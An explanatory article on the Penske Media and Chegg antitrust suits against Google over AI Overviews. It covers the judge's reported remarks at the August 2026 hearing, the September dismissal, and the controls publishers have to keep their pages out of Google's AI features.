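# Penske v. Google: the judge's remark that Google's use of publishers' content for AI "seems really unfair"

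## What is Penske v. Google about, and what did the judge have to decide?

On 25 August 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., heard argument on whether to dismiss two antitrust suits against Google, one by the magazine publisher Penske Media and one by the education technology company Chegg. During the hearing he said that Google's use of publishers' content for AI "seems really unfair". The remark was not a ruling, and on 30 September he dismissed both suits.

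Both suits concern AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above the links on many search results pages. According to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*, Chegg and Penske alleged that publishers must let Google use their content in these answers if they want to stay in its search results. The two companies also alleged that they lost revenue as fewer people visited their sites. Google denies wrongdoing.

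### How a web page earns money, and where AI Overviews come in

One article in Penske Media's *Complaint* (2025) illustrates the business that the suit is meant to protect. On 23 July 2025, the day after the singer Ozzy Osbourne died, Rolling Stone published "Ozzy and Me" by Kory Grow, a staff writer who had interviewed Osbourne more than 20 times over 15 years. Google finds pages like this with Googlebot, a program that crawls the web, following links from page to page and copying what it finds. The copy goes into Google's index, a database of page contents and addresses. When somebody searches for "The Real Ozzy Osbourne", Google's software ranks the matching pages in the index, and Grow's article appears first among the ordinary links.

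A reader who clicks through to rollingstone.com pays nothing for the article, but Penske typically earns money each time the page shows a visitor an advertisement (an "impression"). Other pages earn commissions. Rolling Stone's review of wireless earbuds links to Amazon and Best Buy, and Penske will often get a cut if the reader buys a pair there. Some visitors read a few free pieces and then subscribe. All of this income depends on readers clicking through to the site. Visitors who click a link in search results are known as referral traffic, and Penske says that Google supplies almost all of its search traffic and roughly half of its total traffic.

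Google doesn't pay publishers for the copies in its index or charge them for the visitors it sends. It makes its money from the advertisements on the results page.

AI Overviews, which Google opened to all US users in May 2024, change the last part of this path. A reader with a question about Osbourne may now find a few AI-written paragraphs at the top of the page. If those are enough, the reader doesn't click, and Rolling Stone shows no advertisement. One of Penske's examples is an AI Overview that paraphrased an article in its fashion trade paper WWD and showed the source only if the reader expanded the box. In May 2025, Google also gave all US users access to AI Mode, which replaces the usual results page with an AI answer.

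### Training and grounding

Google could use Grow's article for AI in two quite different ways, and Penske objects to both.

Training happens before the model answers any questions. Google assembles a large collection of text, and software hides some of the words for the model to predict. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the next predictions more accurate. If Grow's article were in the collection, it would change those numbers slightly. The model might later produce a fact about Osbourne without looking up a page. Models sometimes repeat long passages from their training text, but Penske concedes that they do not memorize many of the works they train on.

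It is uncertain how much of Penske's work went into Google's current models. A Google spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the company trains language models on publicly available text from the open web. Penske also points to C4, a filtered copy of the web that Google built in 2020. C4 supplied 12.5% of the training data for LaMDA, an early Google model, and a 2024 study by Ziff Davis, another publisher, found Penske's sites among the largest news and media sources in C4. This is decent evidence about LaMDA, but Penske has to infer that Google kept adding to the same training data for its newer models.

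Grounding happens when a user enters a query. Google fetches relevant pages from its index and passes their text, along with the query, to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Court papers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search about Ozzy Osbourne could retrieve Grow's article and return a paraphrase of it within seconds, even if the article was too recent for the model to have trained on it.

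Training and grounding threaten different income. With training, the main loss is a licence fee that Google might otherwise have paid. Grounding could also cost Penske a fee, but it produces answers that may keep readers from clicking as well. Grounding uses the same index as ordinary search, so a publisher that blocks Googlebot to avoid it also disappears from search results.

### The parties, and a judge who already knew Google

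Penske owns more than 25 titles, including Rolling Stone, Variety, Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter. It counts over 120 million visitors a month in the United States and employs nearly 800 people in publishing. Chegg sued Google before Penske did, in February 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google responded publicly to Penske's suit by saying that AI Overviews "send traffic to more sites" and calling the claims "meritless", according to Search Engine Land.

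Judge Mehta had presided over the US government's case about Google Search. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, the market for search engines that cover the whole web. He found that Google handled 89.2% of all queries and 94.9% of those on mobile devices, while Microsoft's Bing handled 5.5% of all queries. Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts with Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and wireless carriers that made it the default search engine on their products. It paid $26.3 billion under those contracts in 2021.

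This gave Penske a large head start, since proving that a company has monopoly power is usually slow and expensive. But Penske still had to show a new violation. US law forbids only certain ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, not having one, and the 2024 ruling found that Google had broken the law through the contracts, not through anything it did to publishers.

Ten days before Penske sued, the judge rejected a government proposal to give publishers more power to opt out of Google's AI products. He did so in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, dated 2 September 2025. In the passages Penske Media quotes, he said the proposal "does not fit the wrong" and that he lacked the evidence to support it.

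The monopoly ruling is now before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and both sides are challenging parts of it. Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win* that Google wants the court to throw out both the monopoly finding and the order to help rival search engines with data and search results. The enforcers want to keep the finding but reverse the decision that let Google go on sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Perlman (2026) reported on 23 November, in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, that the court will hear the appeals in January. The finding stands until the court rules. If Google wins, any publisher that sues on Penske's theory will have to prove the search monopoly from scratch.

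### What Penske claimed

Most publishers and authors who have sued AI companies have relied on copyright law, where the question is whether the copying was permissible. CJR (2025) called Penske's suit a new tack and noted that two copyright cases, against Anthropic and Meta, had gone badly for authors that June. Penske sued under antitrust law, which protects competition, so it had to argue that Google's conduct damaged a market as well as a publisher.

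The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act. Its section 1 covers agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 covers monopolization. Penske began with reciprocal dealing, monopolization, leveraging, attempted monopolization and unjust enrichment. It added a tying claim in December 2025, as MLex's *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025) recorded. By the time of Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), the list was:

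- Coercive reciprocal dealing, an arrangement in which a powerful company will sell to you only if you also supply it: Google sends search visitors only to publishers that also give it content for AI.
- Monopoly maintenance: free content gives Google an edge over AI rivals that have to pay, and so protects its hold on search.
- Tying, which means making access to one product conditional on taking a second, separate one: Google ties AI Overviews to its search engine.
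- Monopoly leveraging: Google uses its power in search to gain ground in online publishing.
- Attempted monopolization: Google is trying to take over online publishing and has a dangerous chance of succeeding.
- Unjust enrichment, a claim from outside antitrust law: Google profited from Penske's work and should pay for it.

Much of Penske's case rests on the argument that Google, because it has nearly all of the search market, is in effect the only buyer for the pages a search engine needs. Economists call this kind of buyer's power monopsony, and Penske says Google has used it to set the price of content at zero. Penske asked for triple damages, which antitrust law allows, and for an order to stop the conduct.

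Google answered that it was only declining to deal with Penske on the terms Penske wanted, which the law generally permits, and that AI Overviews improved its own product.

### What a judge decides on a motion to dismiss

None of these claims reached a trial, or even the exchange of evidence that comes before one. Google filed a motion to dismiss, which asked the judge to end the case at the outset because the facts alleged in the complaint would not break the law even if they were all true. In ruling on such a motion, the judge assumes that those facts are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Penske alleged, for instance, that by the end of 2024 its affiliate revenue from search had fallen by more than a third from its peak, a figure that Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* repeats. Judge Mehta did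 not have to decide whether that figure was right or whether AI Overviews had caused the decline, because he assumed both for the purposes of the motion.

The assumption applies to facts but not to legal labels. To avoid dismissal, a complaint that alleges an "agreement" must give facts that make one plausible, such as who promised what to whom. The Supreme Court set this standard in an antitrust case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional telephone companies of secretly agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. The companies had stayed out, but each had its own reasons to do so, and the Court held that such parallel behaviour was not enough to suggest an agreement. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court extended the standard to civil cases generally and told judges to use common sense in applying it.

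Google, arguing for dismissal, urged the judge not to "turn a blind eye" to common sense. Penske Media replied that common sense and what the judge had learned about Google in the government's case counted against dismissal.

If Penske had won at this stage, it would have gained access to Google's internal documents and a chance to prove its case, but not a finding that Google had done anything wrong. Google's win, by contrast, ended the case in that court. Judge Mehta ruled only that the alleged facts did not amount to an antitrust violation. He did not decide how much traffic publishers have lost.

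### How the case reached the August hearing

- February 2025: Chegg sues Google.
- 12 September 2025: Penske sues.
- 6 November 2025: Google files its first motion to dismiss the Penske suit, a date that comes from The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*.
- December 2025: Penske amends its complaint, so Google has to file again.
- 12 January 2026: Google moves to dismiss the amended complaint.
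- 12 February 2026: Penske files its opposition.
- May 2026: Judge Mehta refuses a request for oral argument.
- 25 August 2026: He hears oral argument after all.
- 30 September 2026: He dismisses both suits. In Penske's case he does so "without prejudice", which leaves room for a new attempt, and Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* adds that Penske can also appeal.

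Judges often decide motions to dismiss from the written briefs alone. Chegg and Penske asked to argue in person because, in March, Judge Mehta had dismissed a similar suit by the publishers of some local newspapers, and they wanted to explain why theirs was different "in outcome-determinative ways" (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss*, 2026). In May he called the request "unnecessary" but said he would schedule argument "if needed" once he was ready to take up the motions (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*, 2026). He then held a hearing in August, which suggests that the briefs had left him with questions.

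## What did the judge say on 25 August 2026, and how do we know?

The hearing took place on a Tuesday afternoon in Courtroom 10 of the federal courthouse in Washington. Two legal news services published stories that evening. Law360 ran Foretek (2026), *Publishers Say Google Would Gut Web Traffic To Win AI Race*, and MLex ran May (2026), *Google’s AI search built on 'backs of publishers,’ US judge says*. The longest first-hand account comes from Jason Kint, who sat in the courtroom, posted about the hearing on social media, and wrote it up two days later in Kint (2026), *Forget it. Publishers can’t leave Google. That’s a problem*.

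Kint openly advocates for publishers. He runs Digital Content Next, a trade body of more than 60 media companies, according to *Testimony of Jason Kint* (Kint, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee. In his article he twice follows the judge's words with "Exactly", and in one post he answers an argument by Google's lawyers with an abbreviated expletive.

Most of the other coverage is based on Kint's account. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work on search rankings, built its story on his posts and quoted them at length. Readers who saw the remark in several places that week were therefore often reading the same witness's account.

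Federal trial courts generally bar the public from recording hearings. AdExchanger reported that Kint took notes on paper at another Google antitrust trial, where the court banned phones and laptops. An official transcript would settle the judge's exact words on 25 August, but none of the published accounts quotes one.

### The remarks, and where the versions differ

| What Judge Mehta reportedly said | Who reported it |
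|---|---|
| The situation "seems really unfair" | May; Kint, as "all seems really unfair" |
| Google has been "vacuuming" up publishers' content | May |
| Google built its AI search "on the backs of the publishers" | May (shortened, in his headline); Kint |
| Product improvements aren't "fully immune" from antitrust scrutiny | May; Kint, without "fully" |
| Publishers can't control how Google uses their content, a problem for which he has "sympathy" | Kint |
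| A market is clearly forming for the content that AI products need (paraphrase) | Kint |
| The situation is in some respects like an "essential facility" | Kint |

The judge's best-known remark, "seems really unfair", is also one of the best attested. May and Kint both quote it, and May's story appeared two days before Kint's article. They differ on what the judge was calling unfair. In May's account, it was the way Google had been vacuuming up content to improve its AI search results. In Kint's posts, the judge was pushing back against Google's lawyers, who had just described AI Overviews as a "product improvement" and played down any bargain with publishers. In Kint's article, the remark comes after the judge acknowledged that publishers have no control over how Google uses their work and asked why that wouldn't expose Google to antitrust scrutiny.

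These versions are compatible, and "all" in Kint's quotation suggests that the judge had all of this in mind. But the difference would matter to a court. Taking content without paying is mainly a complaint about price, whereas lack of control is a complaint about conditions, such as Penske and Chegg's allegation that a publisher couldn't accept search without accepting AI Overviews too. That kind of allegation is closer to what antitrust law covers. The reports don't show which complaint the judge had in mind.

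The two accounts of the "immune" remark differ by one word. In Kint's, the judge said that product improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny", while in May's, the judge said that they aren't "fully immune". Both versions leave Google open to a challenge, but May's also implies that a company improving its product gets some protection. The judge may have made the point twice in different words. If the judge made it only once, May's version is probably the accurate one, because someone taking notes is more likely to drop an adverb than to add one, and Kint was no less likely than May to miss a word.

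The judge wrote in his 30 September ruling that the court is not "unsympathetic" to publishers, according to Press Gazette, which supports Kint's account of his sympathy. This makes it easier to trust Kint on the remarks for which he is the source. His bias is more likely to have affected which remarks he reported than how accurately he reported them. Someone who wanted Google to win might have included harder questions for Penske and Chegg, and Kint's article has none.

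The "essential facility" remark is the most surprising. An essential facility is something that competitors need and can't reasonably build for themselves. In the classic example, a group of railways controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court required the group in 1912 to admit other railways on fair terms. Lower courts later developed this into a general doctrine, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it declined either to recognize or to repudiate it. According to Kint, Judge Mehta said that the question was beyond his pay grade, which was a fair description of a trial judge's position.

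### What the lawyers said

Google's lawyers said several times that AI Overviews are a product improvement. They also disputed that Google had ever made a deal with publishers to exchange traffic for crawling. Kint quotes them as calling the supposed deal a "vague historical course of dealing", a phrase he found almost funny. But Penske itself had relied on a "historical course of dealing" to argue that an agreement existed, so Google's lawyers were mostly repeating Penske's wording with "vague" added.

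According to Kint, they also called the prospect of eventual harm to publishers "way too speculative". In its written filings, as Search Engine Journal summarized them, Google also argued that publishers can always opt out of indexing and that the lawsuits amount to a demand that it stop the natural evolution of search.

Penske's lawyer answered the point about opting out by telling the judge that publishers "by and large can't say no to this".

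Chegg's lawyer dealt with a different weakness. Google needs websites to search, so a judge might doubt that it would harm publishers if doing so would also ruin its own product. Foretek reported the lawyer's answer that Google would probably rather cannibalize its supply, and the whole internet with it, than lose the AI "arms race". Google would have a motive because losing to a rival AI company now might hurt it more than a poorer web later. But the lawyer needed facts in Chegg's complaint to make this argument about Google's behavior plausible.

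Search Engine Journal attributed a lawyer's argument to the judge. In the fourth of his five posts, Kint wrote that the judge had observed a market forming for AI inputs. In the next sentence he wrote that *Penske* had pointed to OpenAI and Perplexity as competitors that pay for content, while Google uses its search monopoly to get the same material for nothing. Search Engine Journal quoted this post in full, but wrote just above it that the judge had "noted that other AI companies are paying for content" while Google pays nothing.

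Kint's attribution is better because he was in the room and Penske had already made much the same argument in its February brief, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The error matters because Search Engine Journal said the comment gave "an idea of where the judge was leaning". On Kint's account, the judge saw a market forming, and it was Penske's lawyer who said Google was abusing its monopoly to avoid paying in that market.

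### What a remark from the bench decides

The remark did not decide any legal question or bind Google, the publishers, another court or the judge himself. A judge can rule aloud during a hearing, but Judge Mehta ruled in writing 36 days later. The remark was also not a finding of fact, because neither side presents evidence at a hearing on a motion to dismiss. A publisher suing Google elsewhere could quote it in a brief, but the judge in that case would not have to give it any weight.

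Judges also use hearings to test the position they expect to take. If Judge Mehta already leaned towards dismissal before the hearing, it would have made sense to press Google's lawyers on the part of their case that bothered him most, so that he could address it in his opinion. He would have known that Penske and Chegg might appeal, and that the appeals court would consider the legal questions afresh. Asking why Google shouldn't face antitrust scrutiny gives its lawyers a chance to explain why.

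A judge who has heard Google's reasons and doesn't believe them could ask the same question. Someone in the gallery would have had trouble telling whether that was why this judge asked it.

### How people read the hearing

Several commentators took the judge's comments as good news for publishers. Search Engine Journal headed part of its article "Not Looking Good For Google" and wrote that the comments seemed to indicate that Penske's case "may survive", but added that he had not yet ruled. The outlet's weekly round-up reported the questions and the lack of a ruling without predicting the outcome. In *Judge Questions Google’s Latest Traffic Grab From Publishers in Penske vs Google*, on the trade blog Strategic Revenue, Colascione wrote that the questions suggested the judge was taking the publishers' argument seriously.

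Both the round-up and Colascione report that the judge described the situation as "really unfair", without "seems". The omission makes the remark a little less cautious, since a judge might say "seems" when giving a first impression and inviting a lawyer to correct it.

Kint was more cautious about the outcome than some of the people who relied on him. He wrote that the remarks came "much closer to the real issue", and he treated the main question, whether a monopolist may use publishers' dependence to set the terms for AI, as unanswered.

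### Can questions at oral argument predict a ruling?

At the US Supreme Court, the justices' questions predict their votes to some extent. For *The Illusion of Devil's Advocacy* (2004), Sarah Levien Shullman recorded the justices' questions in ten cases and scored how hostile each one was. She found that the justices asked more questions of the side they went on to vote against. John Roberts, shortly before he became Chief Justice, used a simpler method in *Oral Advocacy and the Re-emergence of a Supreme Court Bar* (2005). He counted the questions put to each side in 28 cases, 14 each from the terms that began in 1980 and 2003. The side that got more questions lost 24 of the 28 cases, or 86%.

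Twenty-eight cases is a small sample, but larger studies had similar results. In *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court from the Pattern of Questioning at Oral Argument* (2010), Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found that the number of questions and the number of words in them both helped predict the loser. In *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2019), Bryce Dietrich, Ryan Enos and Maya Sen used more than 3,000 hours of recordings and found that the pitch of a justice's voice also helped predict the justice's vote.

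This is evidence that a judge's tough questions do mean something, contrary to folk wisdom. But applying the 86% to Judge Mehta would be a mistake.

Nobody has published the number of questions each side received, which Roberts's method requires. The accounts of 25 August give only a handful of striking remarks, most of them directed at Google. If the judge asked Penske and Chegg more questions overall, the method would have predicted the result correctly despite those quotations.

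Trial judges and Supreme Court justices may also ask questions for different reasons. Epstein, Landes and Posner give two explanations for the pattern they studied. Justices may ask questions to find out the answers, or to influence colleagues, for example by exposing the weakness of the side they want to lose. A trial judge has no colleagues on the bench to influence, so if much of the pattern at the Supreme Court comes from persuasion, it should be weaker in a courtroom like Judge Mehta's.

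Finally, Supreme Court justices can change the law or overrule their own precedents, so their sense of fairness can affect the result more than a trial judge's can. A trial judge has to follow the precedents of the Supreme Court and the appeals court above him. He can think that a practice is unfair, say so, and still find that he can't stop it under those precedents.

Judge Mehta's own record is a more direct guide, though it is short and mixed. In May 2024, during closing arguments in the government's search case, he repeatedly suggested to Google's lead lawyer that a serious rival search engine was unlikely to emerge, as Fortune (2024) reported. Three months later he ruled that Google was a monopolist, which was consistent with those comments. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he heard final arguments on 30 May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Weighs Big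 Changes to Google, Including Breakup, AI Limits*, 2025). There he called a sale "a little cleaner and a little more elegant" than some of the alternatives, according to Adi Robertson's live coverage for The Verge. But in September he refused to order one (Bloomberg Law, *Google Dodges Chrome Sale in Antitrust Case Ruling; Shares Soar*, 2025).

The judge's March dismissal of the local newspapers' suit was a better basis for a forecast in August 2026. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reported that he found two main faults with the suit in a 41-page order. The newspapers lacked standing, which in antitrust law requires the right kind of injury and the right position in the market. They also hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news. He also found no sign of an agreement to trade news for search traffic, a problem Penske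 shared.

That ruling didn't make the result certain. Penske and Chegg filed different complaints, and The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) called the ruling a setback for Penske but "not death knell". Still, it deserved more weight than a few sentences spoken at a hearing, because it was a reasoned decision by the same judge about the same defendant and much the same conduct.

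The judge had already expressed sympathy for publishers in September 2025. In an opinion that refused to give them more power to opt out, he wrote that blocking Google's crawler altogether was "not a tenable choice" for them. Kint quotes these words.

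## Can a publisher keep its pages out of AI Overviews and stay in Google Search?

Yes, a publisher can do this with a switch that Google finished rolling out to every website on 31 August 2026. When Penske sued in September 2025, the switch didn't exist, and a publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by giving up some or all of its presence in ordinary search results. Judge Mehta's point at the hearing that publishers lack control was accurate for the period Penske was suing over, but it was becoming outdated, because Google completed the rollout six days later.

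### The controls that existed when Penske sued

A publisher can give Google instructions in two main places. One is robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of the site crawlers may fetch. The other is the code of each page, where the publisher can put tags that Google reads after fetching the page.

A publisher that blocks Googlebot in robots.txt almost disappears from Search, though Google may still list just a page's address if other sites link to it. If a page has a noindex tag, Googlebot can still fetch it, but Google leaves it out of Search, including AI Overviews.

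Google-Extended is a label that a publisher can put in robots.txt. Blocking it keeps a site's pages out of the training of future Gemini models, and stops the Gemini chatbot and Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers, from grounding answers on them. Googlebot still visits as before, because Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler. Blocking it has no effect on whether or where the site appears in Search, so the pages also remain available to AI Overviews, which Penske wanted to avoid.

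The closest thing to an opt-out was a tag called nosnippet, which removes the short text preview under a page's link in Google Search but leaves the link. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, the tag also stops the page from being "a direct input" for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A related tag, max-snippet, caps the preview at a chosen number of characters and similarly limits the AI features' use of the page's text.

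Press Gazette's *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content* went slightly too far in saying that Google had made it impossible to leave the AI answers without leaving the main index. A publisher could leave the answers and keep its link if it gave up the preview text underneath. That would put it at a real disadvantage on a page where every competing link has a preview.

Google said it offered no separate controls for AI because AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". Under its guidance for site owners, the ordinary search controls also applied to AI.

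### The new switch

In January 2026, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" a way for sites to opt out of those features specifically. Just over four months later, it began testing one. The setting is in Search Console, the dashboard where site owners manage how their sites appear in Google. A site's content is included in the AI features by default, but the owner can change the setting to exclude it.

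Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the switch, says that excluding a site removes both its links and its content from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google also stops using the site's pages to ground answers in those features. The change generally takes a few days. A publisher can give a directory a different setting from the rest of its site, for example to exclude its reviews but keep its news, though it can't yet do this for single pages.

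The switch doesn't affect training. Google directs publishers to Google-Extended to opt out of that, so a publisher that wants to be in Search and out of Google's AI has to use both. Google may still use the site's text to help Search understand language.

| Setting | Can Google list the page? | Can it show a preview? | Can it use the page in AI Overviews? | Can it train future models on the page? |
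|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot blocked | Bare address at most | No | No | Not from new crawls |
| noindex | No | No | No | Yes |
| Google-Extended blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not Gemini models |
| nosnippet | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| max-snippet | Yes | Up to the limit | Up to the limit | Yes |
| Search Console switch set to exclude | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these settings removes a page from a model that has already trained on it.

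### A Rolling Stone review under each setting

Rolling Stone's review of wireless earbuds depends on commissions. If the page has no restrictions, Google can list the review with a preview and also use it in an AI Overview. Someone who reads the name of the best pair in the Overview can go straight to a shop, and Rolling Stone earns no commission.

Blocking Googlebot or adding noindex would keep the review out of the Overview, but people searching for earbuds would no longer find it. Rolling Stone would then lose all of its commissions from search instead of some of them.

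If Rolling Stone blocked Google-Extended instead, the results page would not change, and the Overview could still name the winning earbuds. The block would withhold the review from future Gemini models, which could be worth something if Google ever wanted to buy a licence.

With nosnippet, Google couldn't use Rolling Stone's text in the Overview, and the link would stay in Search without a preview. A max-snippet limit of 50 characters would allow about eight words, which might be enough to interest a reader without giving away the winner, but leaves little room to promote a review.

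The Search Console switch is the best of these for Rolling Stone. The link and preview stay, and Google can't use the review in the Overview. Rolling Stone loses its citation in the Overview and any readers who would have clicked on it. Google can also still show an Overview based on other publishers' reviews above Rolling Stone's link.

### What Judge Mehta wrote about this in 2025

The judge had considered these controls a year before the hearing, in the September 2025 remedies decision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The decision described publishers as "caught between a rock and a hard place". They depend on Google for visitors, so they have little choice but to let it crawl their sites. They might also want to refuse AI use of the same pages unless Google pays, but Google did not let them refuse that use while still allowing crawling for search.

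He based this partly on testimony from Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search. Google-Extended covered the training of Google's general-purpose models, but publishers couldn't use it to stay out of AI Overviews or to stop Google from fine-tuning its Search models (training them further for a particular job) on their pages. His passage on publishers doesn't discuss nosnippet, so it makes their position look a little worse than it was.

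The government had proposed making Google let publishers opt out product by product, so that a magazine could stay in the search index while refusing to let Google use its content for a language model. The judge rejected this for two reasons. One was a lack of evidence. He had heard testimony about Google's existing controls, but not from "a single publisher". The News/Media Alliance, a trade body, had filed a brief, which doesn't count as testimony.

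The other reason was that an antitrust remedy has to address the violation the court found, which was in Google's distribution contracts, not its treatment of publishers. The judge also considered the proposal too much like regulation.

More evidence wouldn't have got around that second reason. Publishers needed a case about Google's dealings with them, which is what Penske soon brought.

### What the UK ordered

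Under a 2024 law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a company that it designates as having "strategic market status". It can set them for purposes that include fair dealing, and it doesn't have to fit them to an earlier violation. The CMA designated Google in October 2025 and issued its order, the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on 3 June 2026.

The order requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training, including fine-tuning, and from grounding. This applies to the AI features in Search and to separate products such as Gemini. Google may not get around a refusal, for example by paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open datasets that contain the same pages, an exception many publishers opposed.

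According to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the order gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of its terms, and three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in Search.

Google had argued that page-level control would require it to crawl pages repeatedly, burdening both itself and publishers. The CMA found no evidence of this and pointed out that Google already offers page-level tags for other purposes. Google then accepted that it could build the control in nine months. It also said it could exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models used only to write AI answers in Search, but couldn't remove pages already in those models.

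Many publishers had asked for separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA decided that these were unnecessary and would add complexity. Many also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and admit the search one. The CMA thought better controls would work about as well and be more proportionate.

The order protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers that Google shows to users in the UK. Rolling Stone can therefore rely on it when somebody searches for earbuds in London, but not in Los Angeles. Google offers the switch in both cities, but it does so voluntarily in Los Angeles, and the CMA couldn't stop Google from withdrawing it there.

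### Does opting out hurt a site's ranking?

The order forbids Google from ranking a publisher lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It also addresses publishers' fear that Google might retaliate in other countries against those that use the control in the UK. Google's announcement of the control, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, makes the same commitment about ranking, and so does its help page.

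A publisher could still lose a good position without any change in its ranking. Google often shows a row of news articles called Top Stories, and it has begun to put that row inside some AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* reported figures from NewzDash, which tracks news publishers' visibility. Among results for trending news that included Top Stories, 15.5% in the US and 17.46% in the UK had the row inside an AI Overview. Google didn't also show the usual row in those results.

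John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, thinks a publisher that opts out will probably disappear from these embedded rows. Google hadn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hadn't published its sample sizes. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that opts out could lose its place in a prominent feature that is older than AI Overviews, and Google could still truthfully say the switch isn't a ranking signal.

### How much had changed by the hearing

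Google began honouring publishers' choices on 17 June, at first for a limited group of UK sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* reported that some US site owners saw the switch in July, some of them on only a few of the sites they managed. A US publisher therefore might or might not have had it on 25 August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's note that the switch reached all websites worldwide on 31 August.

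The judge's point was still relevant to the case. On a motion to dismiss, he had to work from the facts alleged in Penske's amended complaint, which dated from December 2025, when there was no switch. And a switch that arrived in the summer of 2026 couldn't bring back readers publishers had already lost.

### If publishers can leave, why do most expect to stay?

Google answered the complaint about control by saying that publishers choose to be in its index and can leave. Penske said that losing its search visibility would be "devastating", according to Press Gazette. The judge called leaving untenable, but a year later, in his September 2026 ruling, he wrote that publishers stay open to crawling out of their own interest in search traffic. These statements can both be true, because a publisher with only one good option still has an interest in taking it.

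The new switch lets a publisher refuse AI Overviews and keep its place in Search, which gives Google a better reply to the publishers. The publishers respond that a publisher that opts out while others stay in gives its space to competitors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people search for wireless earbuds and see an AI Overview that cites Rolling Stone. Twenty click the citation and 40 click the ordinary link further down. If Rolling Stone opts out, it loses the 20 clicks from the citation. It probably still gets about 40 from the ordinary link, because the Overview still answers the question, using other reviews. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours".

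If every major reviewer left, the Overview would get worse or disappear, and perhaps 100 people would click through to Rolling Stone. But any one reviewer could then return and become the only good source the Overview cites. Reviewers who agreed to stay out together would risk an antitrust case against themselves, because section 1 of the Sherman Act can apply to competitors who jointly refuse to supply a customer.

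An article with no close substitute gives its publisher more leverage. Kory Grow's "Ozzy and Me," for example, draws on interviews that no other magazine has. But once other sites report what Osbourne told Grow, Google can base an answer on those reports.

Publishers similarly told the CMA that they may feel unable to opt out of AI Overviews because the feature is so prominent. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the switch "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would use it. Part of his objection was that publishers need a way to stop Google's AI from drawing on their sites when it writes answers. Google says the switch does this within Search, so his doubt that publishers will use it is more persuasive than his account of what it does.

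Stuart Forrest, formerly of the publisher Bauer Media, objected that Google included publishers' content in its AI features unless they opted out. He told Digiday that if Google had to ask for permission, it would have to show publishers why they should agree. Publishers had no figures on how many clicks the AI features sent them. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) named the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews among those waiting for such figures.

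In the first week of December, just before the UK deadline, Google began adding clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode to its reports for publishers worldwide. The reports combine the figures for the two features and don't list individual searches, according to International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

Rolling Stone can use the new data to see how many clicks it would lose by leaving AI Overviews (20 in the example), but not how many readers would scroll down to its ordinary link instead. To find that out, it would have to exclude one directory for a few weeks and compare that directory's traffic with that of a similar one that stayed in.

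Some publishers have reasons to stay in AI answers that don't depend on clicks. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* quoted an executive whose company sells brands its influence over what AI answers say about them, which it couldn't do if it withdrew from those answers. A news publisher's head of search told Digiday's *Media Briefing*, "I'd rather be there than not."

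Before the order, researchers Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, a former Google engineer, argued that an opt-out would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice, according to Search Engine Journal. The CMA still expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. It will monitor how many publishers use them and whether Google pays for more content, and says it will bring forward further measures if needed.

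## How much traffic do AI Overviews take from publishers?

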